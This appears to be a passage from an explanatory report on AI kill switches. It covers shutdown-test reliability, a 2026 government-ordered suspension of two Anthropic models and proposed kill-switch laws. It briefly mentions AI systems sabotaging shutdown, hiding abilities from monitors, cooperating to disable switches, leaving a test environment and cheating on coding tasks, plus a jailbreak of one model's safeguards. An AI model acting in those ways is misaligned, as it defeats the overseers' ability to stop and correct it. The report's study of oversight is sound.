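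The program, a router, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told this function when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. In July 2012, a technician installing new code on eight servers missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old function, so orders with that setting activated the old function on the missed server. The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

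Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares. If these positions had grown evenly, they would have passed the limit within the first second. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but the account's limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders.

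Knight also had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading, losing an average of about $10 million a minute. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Since they didn't yet know the cause, they should have disconnected the router before looking for it.

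An independent limit on Knight's total position would have helped, provided it could block orders. So would a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a control the SEC said was missing. A watchdog timer would not have helped, because the router was running quickly and without interruption. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

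### How often to test the switch

Refineries and chemical plants have had automatic shutdown systems for decades, and their engineers use a simple formula to decide how often to test them. Let λ be the average number of failures per year that stay hidden until a test, and *T* the time between proof tests in years. If λ*T* is small, it is roughly the probability that the switch fails between two tests. On average, the failure happens halfway through the interval, so the switch is broken for the remaining *T*/2. The share of time for which it is broken is therefore

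λ*T* × (*T*/2) / *T* = λ*T*/2.

Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the switch will not work if an emergency comes at a random time. For a switch that fails once in 50 years, λ is 0.02 per year. With yearly tests, the switch is unavailable 0.02 × 1/2 = 1 per cent of the time.

Software switches can fail much more often, because they break when somebody changes the system around them. Suppose the insurer updates its claims software 20 times a year and one update in 50 disables the switch, perhaps by giving the agent a new login that the switch doesn't revoke. Then λ is 0.4, or one failure in two and a half years:

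| Time between tests | Unavailable, one failure in 50 years | Unavailable, one failure in 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| One month | 0.08% | 1.7% |
| One year | 1% | 18% |
| No test for ten years | 9% | 75% |

A switch that is already broken can't break again, so the simple formula gives figures that are too high for the largest values. The table therefore uses the exact calculation. An insurer whose switch breaks mainly through updates should test it after every update as well as at fixed intervals.

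If an emergency arises once in five years and the switch is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, the two coincide about once in 500 years. At 18 per cent unavailability, they coincide about once in 28 years. These estimates hold only if emergencies and switch failures are independent, which they are not if the same update makes the agent misbehave and disables the switch.

The tests must also exercise the whole switch. Suppose a monthly test checks that the agent's process ends, but not that payments stop, and so finds only 80 per cent of possible failures. The insurer discovers the rest at a full test every five years. For the switch that fails once in 50 years, the unavailability is then

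0.8 × 0.08% + 0.2 × 0.02 × 5/2 = 0.07% + 1% = 1.07%.

Nearly all of it comes from the part that the monthly test leaves out. A fuller test of the insurer's switch would go like this:

1. Let the agent process invented claims and pay them into the insurer's own test account, through the same gateway and bank as real ones.
2. Without warning, ask whoever is on duty to stop it, including at night.
3. Record how long it takes until the last payment goes out, and how many arrive after the stop.
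4. Try to make a payment with the old login from another machine, which should fail.
5. Restore the service and check that the switch is ready again.

The last step matters because tests can cause faults. If one test in 1,000 leaves the switch disconnected until the next test, the switch is unavailable for an extra 0.1 per cent of the time, however often the insurer tests. Tests can also do direct harm. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger loss, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with artificial data. One of its trading desks was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

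A clean record of tests proves little at first. After a year of monthly tests without a failure, the insurer can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that λ is below 3 a year, which would mean an unavailability of up to 12.5 per cent. Evidence for a rate as low as one failure in 50 years has to come from many similar switches or a long history. Even so, a few tests will reveal a switch that never worked. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by Kiteworks, which sells data security software, had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. A vendor's survey may overstate the need for such products, but the true figure would have to be several times smaller for the gap to be unimportant.

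### Attackers and false trips

An off switch is also a new way to cause an outage. Anyone who steals the login to the insurer's switch can stop its payments. If the AI stops when its permission isn't renewed, an attacker only has to block the renewals. If the written rules that take over are easier to exploit than the AI, a fraudster without access to the switch could submit strange claims until the monitors raise an alarm and the AI is switched off.

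Requiring two people to approve a shutdown protects against a stolen login but makes the switch less reliable. Suppose each authorised person can respond within ten minutes 95 per cent of the time. If two particular people must both approve, the switch works in time only about 90 per cent of the time, and that 10 per cent failure rate is far higher than the 1 per cent from yearly testing. If any two of four people can approve, the switch works in time 99.95 per cent of the time. The insurer could let anyone on duty hold payments, since a mistaken hold does little harm, but require two people to shut down the whole claims service.

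Automatic switches are faster than manual ones but can trip when nothing is wrong, so industrial plants often use three sensors and shut down only if at least two detect a fault. If each of three monitors raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of days and detects 90 per cent of faults, and their errors are independent, requiring two to agree cuts false alarms to 0.03 per cent of days and raises detection to 97 per cent. Most of this benefit disappears when the monitors fail together, for example when a storm disrupts all three.

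OpenAI uses a compromise between a manual and an automatic switch. Gulf News reports that when OpenAI receives one of its most severe monitoring alerts, it pauses the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The activity should therefore stop even if nobody answers. A half-hour delay may be acceptable for a research run, but at Knight's average rate of loss it would have cost the firm about $300 million. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

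### Cutting off everyone to stop some

In June 2026, Anthropic could shut off access to its newest model but could not tell which users it had been ordered to cut off. It had released the model in two versions on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those among its own employees. The Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

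The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

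A switch can separate users only by information the operator has already recorded. Anthropic could have checked everyone's nationality in advance, but this would have meant collecting identity documents from a very large number of people for an order that might never come. The insurer can prepare more easily by labelling each request with the type of claim and the district. It can then later stop the agent for storm claims alone.

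The problem that led to the order also turned out to allow a narrower response. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous, since older models could find the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier is in effect an off switch for single requests. It took more than two weeks to arrive, and harmless programming requests are now blocked more often than before.

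Customers had to cope with the broad cutoff in the meantime. According to a legal article on Mondaq, Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, without liability for the customer's losses. Hosting the model in the UK would not have helped a British customer, because the supplier can shut down a service there remotely. With the numbers of handlers and claims used earlier, an insurer that lost its model for 19 days would build up a backlog of 11,400 claims and need another 38 days to clear it.

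The article recommends that businesses test their plans for losing an AI service and consider using older models, on the grounds that governments are less likely to withdraw them. ITPro's interviewees add that a company first needs a list of which processes depend on which model, and that small companies are especially exposed because many rely on the same few models. In this case, an insurer that had already tested Opus 4.8 on its claims could have switched to it the same evening.

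## Who must provide an off switch and who may use it

When a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, no US law required the company to have an off switch. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would require one, but none had passed by late November. A European Union law already provides for a stop function, but the relevant duties do not begin until December 2027.

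### The stop function in the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that scores borrowers, screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in a regulated product such as a lift.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to notice anomalies, override or reverse an output, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The Act gives these abilities to staff at the organization using the system, so a bank's employee could stop a credit model without asking the supplier or a regulator. But it requires them only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves the provider some room to decide what kind of stop is enough.

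Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this, but does not have to. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after release, following a written plan. Much of this data has to come from customers. A customer who has reason to think that the system poses a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

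National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system. The European Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models, such as one an insurer might rent. These powers let officials give legal orders to companies, but not switch systems off themselves.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In practice, the postponement also delays Article 72, because it applies only to high-risk systems. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

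The insurer's claims model would probably not be subject to any of these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not decisions on burglary or flood claims.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would cover a company that meets three conditions:

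- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- It offers that system to others, for example through an interface.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that few companies would reach the revenue threshold. The threshold could also exclude some of the newest models. If the $500 million must come from a single model, one released this year is exempt until next year at the earliest, because it earned nothing last year. A company that only publishes a model's weights for others to run would probably be exempt as well. The Department of Homeland Security could close such gaps, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days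 and every year after that.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the department must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. These measures resemble the insurer's series of responses to an alarm, but the bill does not require the final rules to include them.

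The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the four required actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
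- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company would carry out the order itself. The bill would not give the department direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

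A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. The bill would give its customers, such as an insurer that lost its claims model, no right to challenge the order.

Lieu's bill does not count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach at Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have applied to the incident that did most to draw attention to it. A lawyer could argue that it did apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. But the bill might still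 not have applied, because an unreleased model would have earned nothing from customers. The draft on Lieu's website dates from 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly.

On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it lapses, he will be well placed to bring it back, since House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and will control the chamber.

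### Two narrower bills

The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns the organisations that use agents more than the companies that develop models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed it in September 2026, though reports differ on the day. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives 3 September, Gottheimer's press release gives 9 September and ITPro gives 15 September.

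According to the release *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the bill would have NIST write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built it, monitoring it in real time and revoking its access at any moment. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. For everyone else, the standards would be guidance. An insurer could use them to design the expiring bank login described earlier, which does not depend on the model's supplier.

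Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. He feared that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

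Paul's objection blocked the shortcut, but the bill can still go through the ordinary procedure. Representative Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September.

### California and the United Kingdom

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to shut them down fully. It would also have required yearly independent audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. On 18 September 2026, he issued an executive order that sets up a panel of experts to advise on AI safety and calls for recommendations on an emergency shutoff for advanced AI and on independent verification that it works. Newsom explained that the federal government had failed to create any meaningful oversight (The Indian Express, 2026). The panel does not appear to have published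 any recommendations by early December.

Congress could limit what California does with them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, circulated a revised outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

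The UK has no general AI law, and its government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, as Hale reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). The headline's point is that Britain would still be exposed to superintelligent systems built in the United States. This is a good objection to a switch that covers only British-built systems. It is a weaker objection to requiring suppliers to be able to cut off a foreign model's British users, which American suppliers can already do from abroad. Cutting off those users would stop a faulty claims service in Leeds, but not an agent attacking British networks from a server in Texas.

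### The dispute over who should hold the switch

Supporters of a mandatory off switch want it as a guaranteed minimum. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, stresses that companies are already deploying increasingly advanced models and autonomous agents. Most large suppliers can presumably cut off their customers today, as Anthropic did, but they are free to lose that ability or to build systems without it. Darren Guccione, who runs the company Keeper Security, told ITPro that a switch would not make AI secure by itself but would set a baseline for emergencies. Public worry gives the idea political support. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

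Critics doubt that a switch could stop the most dangerous systems. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down. The Indian Express adds that hackers might take over the switch, that agents might cooperate to disable it, and that building it into chips instead could take years. These objections are much stronger for some incidents than for others. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that blocking a malicious customer of a commercial model may require only an address filter or a restriction on access. The AI Kill Switch Act suits that case but is far less suited to an escaped agent, because the Secretary's order would bind only the covered company and not, for instance, a network provider or a stranger running a copy of the weights.

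The bill would also leave the government dependent on the companies it is meant to restrain, as DW observes. But giving officials their own access to the servers would create another route for attackers, and officials would know less than the company's engineers about what else a shutdown would break.

Collateral damage is a stronger objection. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that workflows could fail overnight if a model disappeared, particularly if officials acted too aggressively or without clear standards. Suppose a shutdown would cost a model's customers $50 million a day, and the incident would do $100 million a day in harm if the threat were real. By the rule used earlier for the insurer, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the threat is at least 50 per cent likely to be real. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require this comparison. The department must consider disruption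 to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but an individual order only has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

Frazier mainly complains that lawmakers have left it unclear who may use the switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear on the first two points but weak on the third, because it sets no minimum level of harm for loss of control. An agent that cheats on a programming task is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and models do this often, so a government that wanted to punish a company could probably find a qualifying incident. The company would have to obey the order immediately and could contest it only afterward, first before the official who gave it.

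The bill offers some protection against misuse, because the Secretary would have to report each order and its reasons to Congress, and a court could review it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that a government can already force a shutdown. A law with defined grounds and a right of appeal could restrain officials more than they are restrained now, but only if it replaced their other powers, and this bill would add to them. Requiring a minimum level of actual or threatened harm for every kind of incident would remove much of the danger of misuse. Kennedy's approach avoids political misuse by leaving the decision to the developer, but the developer may hesitate to switch off its main source of income.

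### Whether anyone must prove that the switch works

The laws and proposals differ in whether they require proof tests, or any other evidence that the monitoring and the switch work:

| Law or proposal | Position in late 2026 | Who could stop the system | Proof that monitoring works | Proof that the switch works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, high-risk duties from December 2027 | The user's staff, or the provider on an authority's order | A monitoring plan, with no required detection rate | Tests before release, but no fixed schedule afterwards |
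| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | The company, or the company on Homeland Security's order | None | An audit after an order |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed in the House | The organisation that uses the agent | Left to NIST's standards | Left to NIST's standards |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Fast track blocked in the Senate, similar bill in the House | The developer | None in Kennedy's description | None in Kennedy's description |
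| California's order | Awaiting the panel's recommendations | Undecided | Undecided | Independent verification under study |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring proof. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before release, against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance, to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements, including the stop function. However, providers choose the thresholds, and for most systems outside regulated products they also assess their own compliance. A provider could meet the monitoring duty with a test that has very little power to detect a fault, unless an authority examined the plan closely.

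The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to "maintain a technical capability" to stop its model, but does not require the company to test it. The department would have to verify that a company had carried out an order, so the first independent check of the switch could come during an emergency. The department could investigate earlier, because the bill lets it demand documents and testimony, and it might write tests into its rules, but the bill does not require it to do either.

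One clause could even excuse a company whose switch fails when needed. Under this clause, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this covers a company that receives an emergency order, finds that its switch doesn't work and repairs it four weeks later. At $20 million a day, that company could avoid more than $500 million in penalties. Congress could limit the exception to defects that a company finds in its own tests, which would reward testing.

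The bill's reporting rule has a similar flaw. A company must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but the bill does not require companies to monitor for incidents, so a company with poor monitoring would have less to report.

Guccione expects a legal requirement to replace vendors' assurances with controls that customers can verify. None of the American bills, as they stand, would give customers a way to verify those controls. An insurer can instead ask for one in its contract, and TechTarget reports that some companies already negotiate shutdown terms with their AI vendors. Useful terms would include the date and result of the supplier's last full shutdown test, how long it took, and the right to see the next one. The insurer would still have to test its own means of stopping payments, because no supplier can do that for it.
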